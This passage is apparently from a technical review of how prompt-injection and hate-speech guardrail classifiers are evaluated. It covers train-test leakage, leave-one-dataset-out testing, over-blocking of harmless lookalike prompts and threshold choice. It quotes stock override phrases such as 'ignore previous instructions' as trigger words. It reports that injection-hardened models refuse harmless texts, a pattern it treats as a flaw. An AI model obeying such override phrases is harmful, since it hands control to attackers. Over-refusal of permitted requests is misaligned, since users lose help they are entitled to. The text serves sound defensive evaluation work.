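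Two of their other checks can't fill that gap. In one, they shuffle the labels and score Gate's existing predictions against them. The result is at chance level, which they interpret as evidence against leakage. But existing predictions will be unrelated to randomly shuffled labels whether or not there was leakage. To make the check informative, they would have to retrain Gate on the shuffled labels, an option they mention but don't include in the routine check. They also take the close agreement between their five folds, whose F1 scores were between 98.48% and 98.68%, as a sign that nothing leaked, but leakage that affected every fold equally would produce the same agreement.

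### Public test sets in the training data

The easiest place for guardrail developers to get labelled examples is the public datasets that are also used for testing. HaloGuard's training data draw on the training splits of WildGuard, Aegis, Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat. Its headline F1 is an average over seven benchmarks, four of which are the test splits of those same datasets. The developers excluded the test splits from training, but the guardrail was still trained on thousands of prompts from the same sources. A rival that wasn't would be at a disadvantage on those four benchmarks. The careful splitting of HaloGuard's own data doesn't remove this advantage, because the headline F1 comes from the public benchmarks.

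Gate has a similar advantage. In each round of cross-validation, it trains on about four fifths of the items in the 16 public datasets and is scored on the rest. Goehausen and Sousa compare the results with published scores for other products, some of which may not have been trained on those datasets.

Training a classifier on a narrow test suite can also make the suite useless for evaluating it. HateCheck, a suite of test cases for hate-speech detectors, covers seven protected groups. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) warns that a model fine-tuned on such a suite can pass its tests and still miss hate aimed at other groups.

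When a test set overlaps with the training data of the models being compared, evaluators can remove the overlapping examples from the test set. *HateModerate* (2023) tests hate-speech detectors against content moderation policies. The half of its data used for testing contains only newly created examples that none of the models had trained on.

That is harder for detectors built on large language models, because developers first train those models on huge amounts of internet text. Goehausen and Sousa think that text almost certainly includes the deepset, safe-guard and BIPIA datasets, which would affect Gate and its competitors alike. They don't estimate how much this raises scores, and one exposure to a dataset among billions of pages probably helps less than training on its labels. They propose testing on attacks that appeared after the underlying model's training ended.

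### Features that reveal the dataset

A classifier can also score well on test text that has no copy or paraphrase in the training data. Fomin's collection of 105,034 items includes Enron emails, which are all benign, and password-game messages, all of which Fomin labels malicious. A classifier that learns to recognise office email can label every Enron item correctly without having learned anything about attacks. This makes office email a dataset shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only because it reveals which dataset an item came from.

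Fomin's figures allow an estimate of how much such shortcuts could raise a score. Fomin merged the smallest of the original 18 datasets into a similar one. Of the resulting 17, six contain only attacks, five contain only benign text and six contain both. A program that could not read the items but knew which dataset each one came from, and used that dataset's share of attacks as its score, would label 90% of the items correctly and have a ROC AUC of 0.97. An AUC above 0.99 on this collection is therefore much less impressive than it sounds.

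Classifiers can easily detect which dataset an item came from. Fomin trained a classifier to identify each item's source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. That classifier used processed features designed to be easy to interpret. On the raw data that Fomin's main detector uses, the figure was 89.1%.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation prevents a classifier from gaining anything by recognising the test dataset. The procedure is as follows:

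1. Collect several datasets and give them a common set of labels, here malicious and benign.
2. Set one dataset aside and train the classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset that was set aside.
4. Start again with a new classifier and a different dataset set aside, until every dataset has been the test set once.
5. Report the result for each dataset, and a combined result for all the predictions.

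*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* describes two hate-speech models whose macro F1 fell by more than 30 points when tested on other Twitter datasets.

Fomin applied LODO to detectors that read a language model's internal state. The language model processes a prompt, and the detector takes the list of numbers (activations) that one of its layers produces at the end of the user's message. A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum turned into a probability, then classifies the prompt from those numbers. Fomin trained these detectors on four language models and compared LODO with five-fold cross-validation:

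| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The last gap should be 16.9 points if the two AUCs are right.) For Llama, the chance that a random benign item scores higher than a random attack rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. Cross-validation also hides differences between the models. All four score within 0.003 of each other under cross-validation, but the best and worst are 0.091 apart under LODO.

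Six of the datasets have official test splits, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each with and without that dataset's own training data. These are the results for Llama:

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy with its own training data | Accuracy under LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
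| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safe-guard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different items, because Fomin ran LODO on a sample of each dataset rather than on its test split. The deepset test split has only 116 items, so its small gap could be chance, but the larger gaps are too wide to be chance. On jayavibhav, a collection of jailbreaks, injections and benign prompts, the detector's accuracy under LODO is only 19 points higher than the accuracy of passing every item.

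Single-class datasets don't explain all of this. The gap between cross-validation and LODO still averages 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes in reasonable numbers. In Qualifire, 60% of items are benign, so a classifier that could only recognise the dataset would be at most 60% accurate on it, yet the detector reached 95.8% after training on Qualifire data. It must have learned features that separate attacks from benign text within Qualifire but work less well elsewhere, such as how the attacks are phrased or what the labellers counted as an attack.

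### Why removing the shortcuts changed so little

Fomin next tried to find the shortcuts. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. Fomin trained a detector on these features and checked how much each feature's weight depended on any single dataset. If *w* is the weight of a feature when the detector trains on everything, and *w*₋ᵢ its weight without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is

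$$r = \min_i \frac{w_{-i}}{w}.$$

A retention near 1 means that a feature's weight stays about the same whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share ranges from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

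Removing the 14 features did not improve results on unseen datasets, though it should have if they caused the gap. Llama's average AUC under LODO on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information. An Enron email, for example, has a subject line, a signature and a certain way of addressing colleagues, so a detector that can no longer use one of them can still use the others.

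The experiment removed some of the features that reveal which dataset an example came from, but not the information itself, so the result doesn't show that dataset shortcuts are harmless. It also doesn't show that the 14 features cause the gap, and Fomin explicitly doesn't claim that they do.

Low retention is also ambiguous, because Fomin's measure cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real sign of an attack that only one dataset contains. Requests for a secret password, for example, are suspicious anywhere, but if they appear mainly in the password-game data, the classifier will give them much less weight when that dataset is left out.

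Fomin also tried seven standard remedies for classifiers that depend too much on their training sources:

| Remedy | Change in overall LODO result (points) |
|---|---|
| Train the detector so that a second classifier cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight items by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
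| Weight items by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and benign items | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the method |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

None of the seven methods comes close to closing the gap, although Fomin didn't tune them exhaustively. Deleting the 16 directions, the most informative of the seven, raised accuracy on LLMail-Inject (email attacks) by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent (tool-output attacks) by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so removing one damages the other.

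The overlap may come from the data more than from the training method. If every training email with a certain layout is an attack, no algorithm can learn from those examples whether the layout or the instruction matters. Adding harmless emails with the same layout would help a classifier distinguish the layout from the instruction, but Fomin didn't test this.

### How far to trust LODO

Leakage is only one possible cause of a gap between the cross-validation score and the leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) score. The dataset left out may contain a kind of attack that the others lack, or its labellers may have defined an attack differently. Either would lower the LODO score, even if the cross-validation score was a fair estimate for the original mix of text.

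The pooled AUC also combines scores from 17 separately trained detectors, and the same score doesn't mean the same thing for every dataset. In Fomin's results, the threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav. Mismatched scales may therefore cause part of the drop in pooled AUC, but they can't cause all of it, since the AUC within BIPIA alone was only 0.655.

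Results on single-class datasets are especially hard to interpret. Under LODO, the Llama detector caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the detector for the smallest Qwen model caught none. Fomin's benign sources are emails, prompts and instructions, with no harmless tool-use conversations for comparison, so the Llama detector may be recognising the attacks or flagging any conversation in this unfamiliar format.

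Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing can also overstate how well a classifier handles unfamiliar data. If two datasets resemble each other, the classifier still trains on one when the other is left out. Fomin tested this by leaving out whole categories of data. Accuracy on plain harmful requests was 71.1% when one of the two datasets of such requests stayed in the training data, but 44.6% when both were left out. Over the whole collection, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points more than under LODO, so the effect was concentrated in that category.

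Exact copies can have the same effect. Fomin found that 10.5% of the items were duplicates shared between datasets, all of them benign, and described this as leakage that LODO eliminates. But LODO leaves out only one dataset at a time, so if a text in it also appears in another dataset, that copy stays in the training data. Evaluators should remove duplicates across datasets before running LODO.

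For these reasons, a LODO score describes one particular collection of datasets. When Goehausen and Sousa ran LODO on Gate, F1 on the 400-item ilion-bench was far below the average for the left-out datasets, which they attribute to ilion-bench's role-playing structure. Gate's F1 there was already only 74.6% in ordinary cross-validation at the headline threshold, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the low score.

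Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing can underestimate how well a detector will perform for an operator who can train it on labelled examples of the application's own traffic. A test on later traffic from the same application is more relevant for that operator. LODO is better suited to someone who has no such examples and plans to use a detector without further training.

Computation is another limit, because each omitted dataset requires its own training run. A logistic regression trains in minutes, but a developer who fine-tunes a large model would have to do so 17 times for a collection like Fomin's. Shire and Kim list retraining their detectors with one source left out as future work. A faster compromise is to leave out only a few datasets, chosen because they resemble the intended use and differ from the rest.

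The most direct alternative is to label a random sample of the traffic the classifier will receive. *HateDay* (2024) did this for hate speech with 240,000 tweets drawn from everything posted on Twitter on September 21, 2022, covering eight languages and four countries. Unlike LODO, such a sample provides realistic benign text and a realistic share of positives, but it is expensive to label and describes only the day it came from. No fixed test set can measure how a detector performs against an attacker who learns what gets blocked and changes tactics.

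## Do high-scoring classifiers block harmless text that resembles an attack?

Some do, and often. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained has an F1 of 0.988 on their main test split, yet it flags 31% of the harmless security-related prompts they took from public collections. Someone who asks a chatbot why "ignore previous instructions" is a dangerous phrase might never get an answer. This is over-blocking: flagging benign text because it resembles attacks or toxic text. (Several papers call it over-defense.)

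### Why an ordinary test split hides it

Most benign prompts in an ordinary test split have nothing to do with attacks or security. In PIDS-Bench, the benign half consists of paraphrased everyday requests from general instruction collections, and Shire and Kim's DeBERTa model flags only 1.2% of them. If 1% of those 1,848 prompts, about 18, discussed security and the detector flagged every one, its F1 would fall by less than half a point.

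*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) points out that a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary benign text can look strong while over-blocking realistic prompts. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), for example, adding a component that looks for passages similar to known attacks raised a detector's F1 on deepset's test split from 0.033 to 0.378, with no new false positives among the 56 benign prompts. On 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, the same change added ten false positives, raising the false-positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8%.

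### Building a hard-benign set

The remedy is to test on a hard-benign set as well, made up of harmless lookalikes. The 339 prompts in Munirathinam's test are one such set, NotInject. It comes from *InjecGuard*, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) later published as *PIGuard*. They built it in four steps:

1. Rank words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of benign prompts, and pick those that rank much higher among the attacks.
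2. Have GPT-4o-mini, and then three people with security expertise, discard words that aren't typical of attacks.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences with the remaining trigger words: 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three.
4. Check the sentences for accidental injections, first with the model and then by hand.

One of their examples of a harmless trigger is a user asking whether to ignore a warning in some code. They ran several detectors on NotInject, on benign prompts from two other benchmarks, and on attacks:

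| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Other benign prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

NotInject contains only harmless prompts with trigger words, so a detector that passes everything scores 100%. Llama Guard 3 is nearly perfect on it and misses most attacks. Random guessing is therefore a poor baseline for ProtectAI's 56.6% accuracy, which Li and colleagues describe as close to random. A better comparison is how often each detector flags other benign prompts. PromptGuard flags 99% of NotInject prompts but also 73% of other benign prompts, so trigger words can explain only part of its NotInject result. ProtectAI's detector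 flags NotInject prompts at three times the rate of other benign prompts, which is clearer evidence that the words matter.

Newer guardrails do much better on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flags none of the one-word prompts and 3.5% of the three-word prompts, while WildGuard flags 0.9% and 2.7%. IBM's Granite guardrail flags more, at 1.8% and 10.6%. But these models detect harmful content rather than injections, so a low rate doesn't show that they can distinguish an injection from a harmless use of the same words.

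NotInject's other weakness is that its trigger words appear in everyday sentences. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) used 61 harmless texts to test language models trained to resist injections. Models trained with one method, SecAlign, refused 3.3% to 6.7% of the texts that used words such as "ignore" in a general context, but 45% to 65% of those that also contained security terms. The sample is small and the models aren't separate classifiers, but the wide gap suggests that a set like NotInject can miss the worst cases of over-blocking. Li and colleagues themselves say that NotInject may underestimate over-blocking in fields such as healthcare and finance.

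A second method is to filter real prompts by topic. Shire and Kim searched three public collections for prompts on subjects such as security, system prompts and prompt design, and kept 872 regardless of whether any detector flagged them. They also wrote 600 prompts, in eight equal groups such as security education, guardrail design and harmless role-play. The public prompts are closer to what people ask, although the filter and the choice of collections determine the mix. The prompts they wrote can target a particular kind of resemblance to an attack, but their difficulty depends on the writer.

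Guardrails that block harmful requests need different harmless test prompts from those used for prompt-injection classifiers. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) use benign prompts about health, law and politics that contain alarming keywords. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails.

### How PIDS-Bench's detectors fared

Shire and Kim obtained these results at a threshold of 0.5, or at the detector's own setting if it returns only a verdict. They trained the first three detectors themselves.

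| Detector | F1, main test split | Public hard-benign prompts flagged | Written hard-benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word-counting classifier | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

The audit described earlier showed that wrong labels can't explain false-positive rates this high. The choice of threshold can't explain them either. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for their three detectors, over five training runs each, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. With F1 held at 0.95 or more, the lowest false-positive rates averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and the word-counting classifier's lowest rate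 was 24.1%.

In one training run, DeBERTa gave 63% of the hard-benign prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32% a score of 0.9 or more, with few in between. A threshold high enough to let the high-scoring group through would also let many attacks through. An operator willing to miss more attacks can block fewer harmless prompts. With DistilBERT, raising the threshold can reduce the share of all hard-benign prompts blocked to 10%, but recall falls to 79%.

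The rate on public prompts also depends on their source. DeBERTa flags 37.0% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M (a collection of chatbot conversations), 18.3% from OpenAssistant and 4.7% from Dolly. LMSYS supplied three quarters of the prompts. If each collection had supplied an equal share, the overall rate would be 20% instead of 31%. The detectors' training data included paraphrased prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but nothing from LMSYS, which may partly explain the differences.

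Vocabulary is another reason classifiers flag harmless text. Shire and Kim wrote a keyword matcher that looks for phrases typical of injections. On the main test split it catches only 3.5% of attacks and flags no benign prompts, yet it flags 23% of the hard-benign set. The stock phrases are evidently more common in discussions of attacks than in this benchmark's attacks. The word-counting classifier treats words such as "disregard", "system" and "instructions" as strong signs of an attack. It scores a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking at 0.85.

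Flag rates also vary with sentence form. DeBERTa flags 59% of the public prompts that contain constructions such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", compared with 25% of the others. The difference persists within a single collection. Neither result proves which features the neural detectors rely on, because Shire and Kim could inspect only the weights of the word-counting classifier.

The paper suggests that training specifically on injections causes over-blocking, because the two general safety models flag fewer harmless prompts that resemble attacks. I find this argument weak because those two models catch only 37% and 42% of the attacks, and a classifier that flags little will seldom over-block. ProtectAI's detector was also trained on injections, yet it has the lowest over-blocking rate on the public prompts.

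### Training on harmless lookalikes

The obvious fix is to add hard-benign examples to the training data. Shire and Kim added 419 of them, written in much the same way as the 600 written test prompts but with no text in common, and retrained both neural detectors:

| | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompts flagged | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
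| Public prompts flagged | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| Whole hard-benign set flagged | 38.3% | 18.4% | 47.0% | 23.6% |
| F1, main test split | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| F1, specialist subjects | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

Adding examples halved the combined false-positive rate for both detectors, almost entirely because of the written prompts. On the public prompts, DeBERTa's rate hardly changed, and DistilBERT's drop was small enough to be chance variation across five training runs. An evaluator who had only the written prompts would conclude that the problem was solved, so familiar test data can mislead on harmless prompts too. Varying the number of added examples from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference on the public prompts. Shire and Kim didn't try adding examples that resemble the public prompts, which might work better.

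The same doubt applies to InjecGuard's fix. Li and colleagues ran each token in the detector's vocabulary through it separately and recorded which ones it classified as an attack. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens and retrained the detector from scratch with these texts included. The share of NotInject prompts flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. The method needs no hard-benign set for training, but GPT-4o-mini also wrote NotInject, so some of the improvement may be specific to that model's style.

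### Legal text, code and JSON

Classifiers also over-block text that was not chosen to resemble attacks. Shire and Kim tested benign text from four specialist fields. On text from European Court of Human Rights cases, the word-counting classifier had a false-positive rate of 25.2% and DistilBERT averaged 25.4%, although its rate varied widely between training runs. On medical and financial text, both classifiers had rates of about 1% or below. This may be because legal writing is full of orders and obligations, but nobody has tested that explanation.

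The word-counting classifier flagged 0.4% of harmless code, and DistilBERT flagged 2.9%. DistilBERT's low rate isn't evidence that it can tell harmless code from attacks, because it also missed many of the attacks about code.

A prompt's format can matter as much as its subject. Shire and Kim wrapped each of 333 hard-benign prompts as a value in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of the wrapped prompts, compared with 38.3% of the full hard-benign set in its original form. It flagged 79.6% when the prompts were padded with surrounding text, and 91.8% when they were given an opening that looked like a system prompt. The system-prompt opening may make some prompts look like genuine attacks even to a person. The JSON result is harder to dismiss, because tools often return their output in that form.

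### Identity terms, dialect and counter-speech

Toxicity classifiers also flag harmless text that resembles hate speech. *HateCheck* (2020) includes harmless sentences worded much like hateful ones. *Checking HateCheck* lists the templates, which include negated sentences such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" and statements that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. Perspective API wrongly flagged 96% of the negated sentences, 84% of the condemnations that quoted hate, and 72% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. XSTest (2023) tests chatbots in a similar way, using safe questions that sound dangerous.

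Commercial services still flagged harmless text several years later. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them in 2024. On HateXplain, the false-positive rate ranged from 41% for OpenAI's service to 77% for Google's. Google's service also flagged 385 of 400 comments about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were toxic, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless comments.

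Hartmann and colleagues replaced minority identity terms with their majority counterparts in otherwise identical sentences and compared the scores. This rules out the possibility that error rates are high on comments about one group only because those comments are harder to judge. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the versions with the majority term, on a scale from 0 to 1. The likely cause is the training data. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing the neutral identity terms they tested were labelled as hate speech. A classifier trained on such data can reduce its errors by treating those terms as evidence of hate speech, much as an injection detector can treat "ignore" as evidence of an attack.

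They also read a sample of 928 false positives from all five services. Depending on the service, neutral sentences with an identity term made up 6% to 27% of the errors, counter-speech 6% to 9%, and dialect 1% to 7%. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a service flags harmless comments in African-American English. They cite earlier research that found a correlation between features of that dialect and hate-speech labels. They judged up to 13% of a service's sampled false positives to be hateful after all, so some of the original labels were wrong.

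The language models now replacing Perspective API haven't solved this problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) tested guardrails on 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. WildGuard flagged all the reclaimed uses and nearly all the derogatory ones. Every system tested agreed poorly with the community's labels (kappa of at most 0.30), and agreement was worst for the slur reclaimed by Black speakers.

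Two features of the test make the result look worse than it is. WildGuard classifies requests to a chatbot, but the test used standalone posts. The annotators also had to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a classifier can't determine from the text alone. A platform that blocks these slurs no matter who uses them would count WildGuard's classifications as correct. But a filter that flags almost everything containing a slur is no use to a platform that wants to allow reclaimed uses.

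Clarifying a guardrail's policy helps a little. Chance and Chang added a line to the policy given to Google's ShieldGemma, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1, with "reclaimed" as the positive class, rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the lower scores also make ShieldGemma more likely to miss real abuse.

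### From a stress rate to a number of wrong blocks

The main objection to all these figures is that a hard-benign set overstates the errors in real traffic, where few people discuss prompt injection. Shire and Kim agree that their rates don't predict how often a deployed detector will be wrong. But an operator can convert them. If a share *s* of benign messages resembles attacks, and the detector flags a share *f*₁ of those and *f*₀ of the rest, the expected number of wrong blocks among *N* benign messages is

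$$N\,[\,s f_1 + (1-s) f_0\,].$$

For DeBERTa, *f*₁ is 0.314 on the public prompts and *f*₀ is 0.0124 on ordinary ones. Among 10,000 benign messages, that gives:

| Share that resembles attacks | Wrong blocks among those | Wrong blocks among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 124 | 127 |
| 1% | 31 | 123 | 154 |
| 10% | 314 | 112 | 426 |
| 50% | 1,570 | 62 | 1,632 |

The objection holds for a general chatbot where lookalikes, harmless messages that resemble attacks, make up 1% or less of messages, because most wrong blocks there hit ordinary messages. Once the share passes about 4%, most wrong blocks hit lookalikes. A help desk for software developers could easily exceed that share, and a tool for teaching security certainly would. The wrong blocks also fall repeatedly on the same people. If each security question has a 31% chance of being blocked, independently of the others,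 someone who asks ten has a 98% chance of having at least one blocked.

An operator can estimate *s* by running a topic filter over a sample of the application's own messages. The value of *f*₁ is less certain, because it ranged from 5% to 37% across Shire and Kim's three collections. It is better to measure *f*₁ directly by labeling the messages that the filter finds.

A stress set can also understate how often a classifier flags harmless text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* measured false positives on tool outputs by replaying the correct tool calls from two AI agent benchmarks with no attacker present. Nobody selected these outputs for their resemblance to attacks. ProtectAI's detector flagged 8.3% of the public hard-benign prompts in PIDS-Bench, but 30.1% of the tool outputs in one agent benchmark and 66.9% in the other. PIGuard, the renamed InjecGuard, flagged 29.5% in the first,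 including a message whose full text was "Password updated." Because one flagged output is enough to stop a task, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

Both benchmarks simulate their tools, so real rates will differ. But this kind of over-blocking is avoidable. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on the kind of text that agents read, flagged none of the benign outputs in the first benchmark and 0.7% in the second. With its threshold set to flag 1% of benign outputs, it caught 82% of the injections in the first and all of them in the second. False positive rates on emails and web pages did not predict which detectors did well on tool outputs, so developers have to test detectors on their own agent's tool outputs.

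## Where should the threshold be set when detectors are compared?

A detector's recall and false-positive rate both depend on its threshold, so a comparison of two detectors also depends on the thresholds chosen for them. For most purposes, the fairest choice is to set each threshold to give the same low false-positive rate on benign text from outside the test set, and then to report each detector's false-positive rate in the test, though few published comparisons do this.

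### The options and who gains

| Rule for setting the threshold | Detectors that tend to gain |
|---|---|
| The maker's default, often 0.5 | Those that flag a lot, if attacks are common in the test set and the metric is F1 |
| The value with the highest F1 on validation data | Those trained on data like the test set, usually the evaluator's own |
| A value tuned on each test set | Those that the evaluator tunes, if the rivals keep a fixed threshold |
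| One value for all datasets, under a limit on the FPR | Those whose scores mean the same thing from one dataset to the next |
| The value that gives a chosen FPR (matched FPR) | Those that score most attacks above nearly all benign items |

Maximising F1 builds in a particular trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose a detector flags *m* items in a test set with *P* attacks, and TP of the flagged items are attacks, so its F1 is 2TP/(*m* + *P*). If it flags one more item, which has a probability *q* of being an attack, its expected F1 becomes

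$$\frac{2\,TP+2q}{m+P+1}.$$

Flagging one more item, with probability *q* of being an attack, raises the expected F1 only if 2*q* is greater than the old F1. If the scores are true probabilities, the best threshold is therefore half the highest F1 the detector can reach, so weaker detectors should have lower thresholds. A detector whose best F1 is 0.9 should flag anything with more than a 45% chance of being an attack, while one whose best F1 is 0.4 should flag anything above 20%.

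Tuning the threshold on the test set can also exploit the proportion of attacks in that set. Across all of Fomin's datasets combined, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. On BIPIA, tuning added 17 points, and most of that gain probably came from flagging nearly everything, since 95% of the items there are attacks.

### One pair of detectors with two winners

Fomin's main detector, which reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, is known as a probe. On indirect injection, its rank against Meta's Prompt Guard 2 depends on the threshold. The F1 scores here assume equal numbers of attacks and benign items:

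| Detector and threshold | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at 0.5 | 66.7% | 6.8% | 0.77 |
| Prompt Guard 2 at its default | 37.3% | 0.4% | 0.54 |
| Probe, matched to Prompt Guard 2's FPR | 20.5% | 0.4% | 0.34 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe finds far more attacks than Prompt Guard 2 but flags 17 times as many benign items. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold until the two false-positive rates were equal, Prompt Guard 2 found nearly twice as many attacks as the probe. Fomin nevertheless lists as a contribution that the probe leads Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks at a matched false-positive rate. The results support such a lead over Llama Guard (60.4% to 27.4% at a false-positive rate of 3.0%), but not over Prompt Guard 2.

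Fomin moved only the probe's threshold. Lowering Prompt Guard 2's threshold until it flagged 6.8% of benign items would show which detector is better for an operator who can tolerate that rate. The probe's reported recall on indirect injection is also 60.4% at an FPR of 3.0% but only 53.1% at 3.7%, which can't happen if one threshold applies to one set of scores. The 17-point gap at an FPR of 0.4% is larger than that discrepancy, but small differences between the matched results aren't reliable.

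### Default thresholds and judge prompts

Testing a detector at its default threshold shows how it performs for a customer who adjusts nothing. Fomin tested two released injection detectors this way. ProtectAI's flagged 4.2% of benign items and found 8% of indirect injections, while deepset's found 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of benign items. On a balanced set of indirect injections and benign text, these rates would give deepset's detector an F1 of 0.71 and ProtectAI's 0.14. A program that flagged everything would score 0.67, so deepset's lead comes mostly from flagging almost everything. Both detectors return scores, so they could have been compared at a shared false-positive rate, which would have been more informative.

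ProtectAI caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and all of the attempts to extract a password at the same threshold, so an overly strict threshold doesn't fully explain its weakness on indirect injection. That weakness may persist at any threshold.

When a language model acts as the judge, the wording of its instructions works partly like a threshold. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four different prompts and tested each on 10,054 items, a mixture of indirect injections and benign text:

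| Judge prompt | Indirect injections found | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the model it is a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The last prompt made the judge flag 91.1% of harmless BIPIA emails, so its high recall is of little use to an email assistant. However, naming indirect injection in the prompt raised recall and lowered the false-positive rate at the same time, whereas moving a threshold raises or lowers both together.

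A developer can therefore make a new detector look better by comparing it with a badly prompted judge. On the same items, the probe found 68.2% of the injections and flagged 3.4% of benign text. Its recall is 57 points higher than the plain prompt's but only 22 points higher than that of the prompt with examples, which has nearly the same false-positive rate as the probe. Fomin's main comparison uses the plain prompt. An evaluator should choose the judge's prompt on validation data, as with a threshold, and publish the prompt.

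Fomin also asked the judge to reason before answering. On the attacks, the judge always reached the output limit before giving a verdict, so that test shows only that the limit was too short.

### Thresholds chosen on validation data

Shire and Kim chose thresholds for their own detectors by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 and keeping the one with the highest F1 on validation data. They trained DeBERTa five times, changing only the random seed, and got thresholds of 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. The word-counting classifier's threshold was 0.518 every time.

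DeBERTa's performance hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in F1 on the main test split. It flagged an average of 32.8% of public hard-benign prompts, compared with 31.4% when every run used a threshold of 0.5. Most of DeBERTa's scores are close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold through the middle of the range changes few verdicts, and the choice of threshold depends on small chance differences in the validation data. An unstable threshold therefore doesn't by itself mean that the detector is unstable.

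For a detector trained on other data, the choice matters more. When Shire and Kim applied the same rule to ProtectAI's detector, the best threshold was 0.002. The ordinary false-positive rates below follow from their published recall and F1:

| ProtectAI, version 2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| F1, main test split | 0.904 | 0.929 |
| Attacks caught | 85.8% | 91.3% |
| Ordinary benign prompts flagged | 4.6% | 6.0% |
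| Hard-benign prompts flagged | 21.6% | 32.2% |

ProtectAI's detector scores 2.5 points lower on F1 at its default threshold than at a tuned one, whereas the detectors trained for the benchmark do about as well at 0.5 as at their tuned thresholds. Shire and Kim therefore warn against comparing threshold-dependent scores between the two groups. But tuning also increased over-blocking by half. The validation data consist mainly of ordinary prompts, so harmless prompts that resemble attacks had little effect on which threshold gave the highest F1.

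### Matching the false-positive rate

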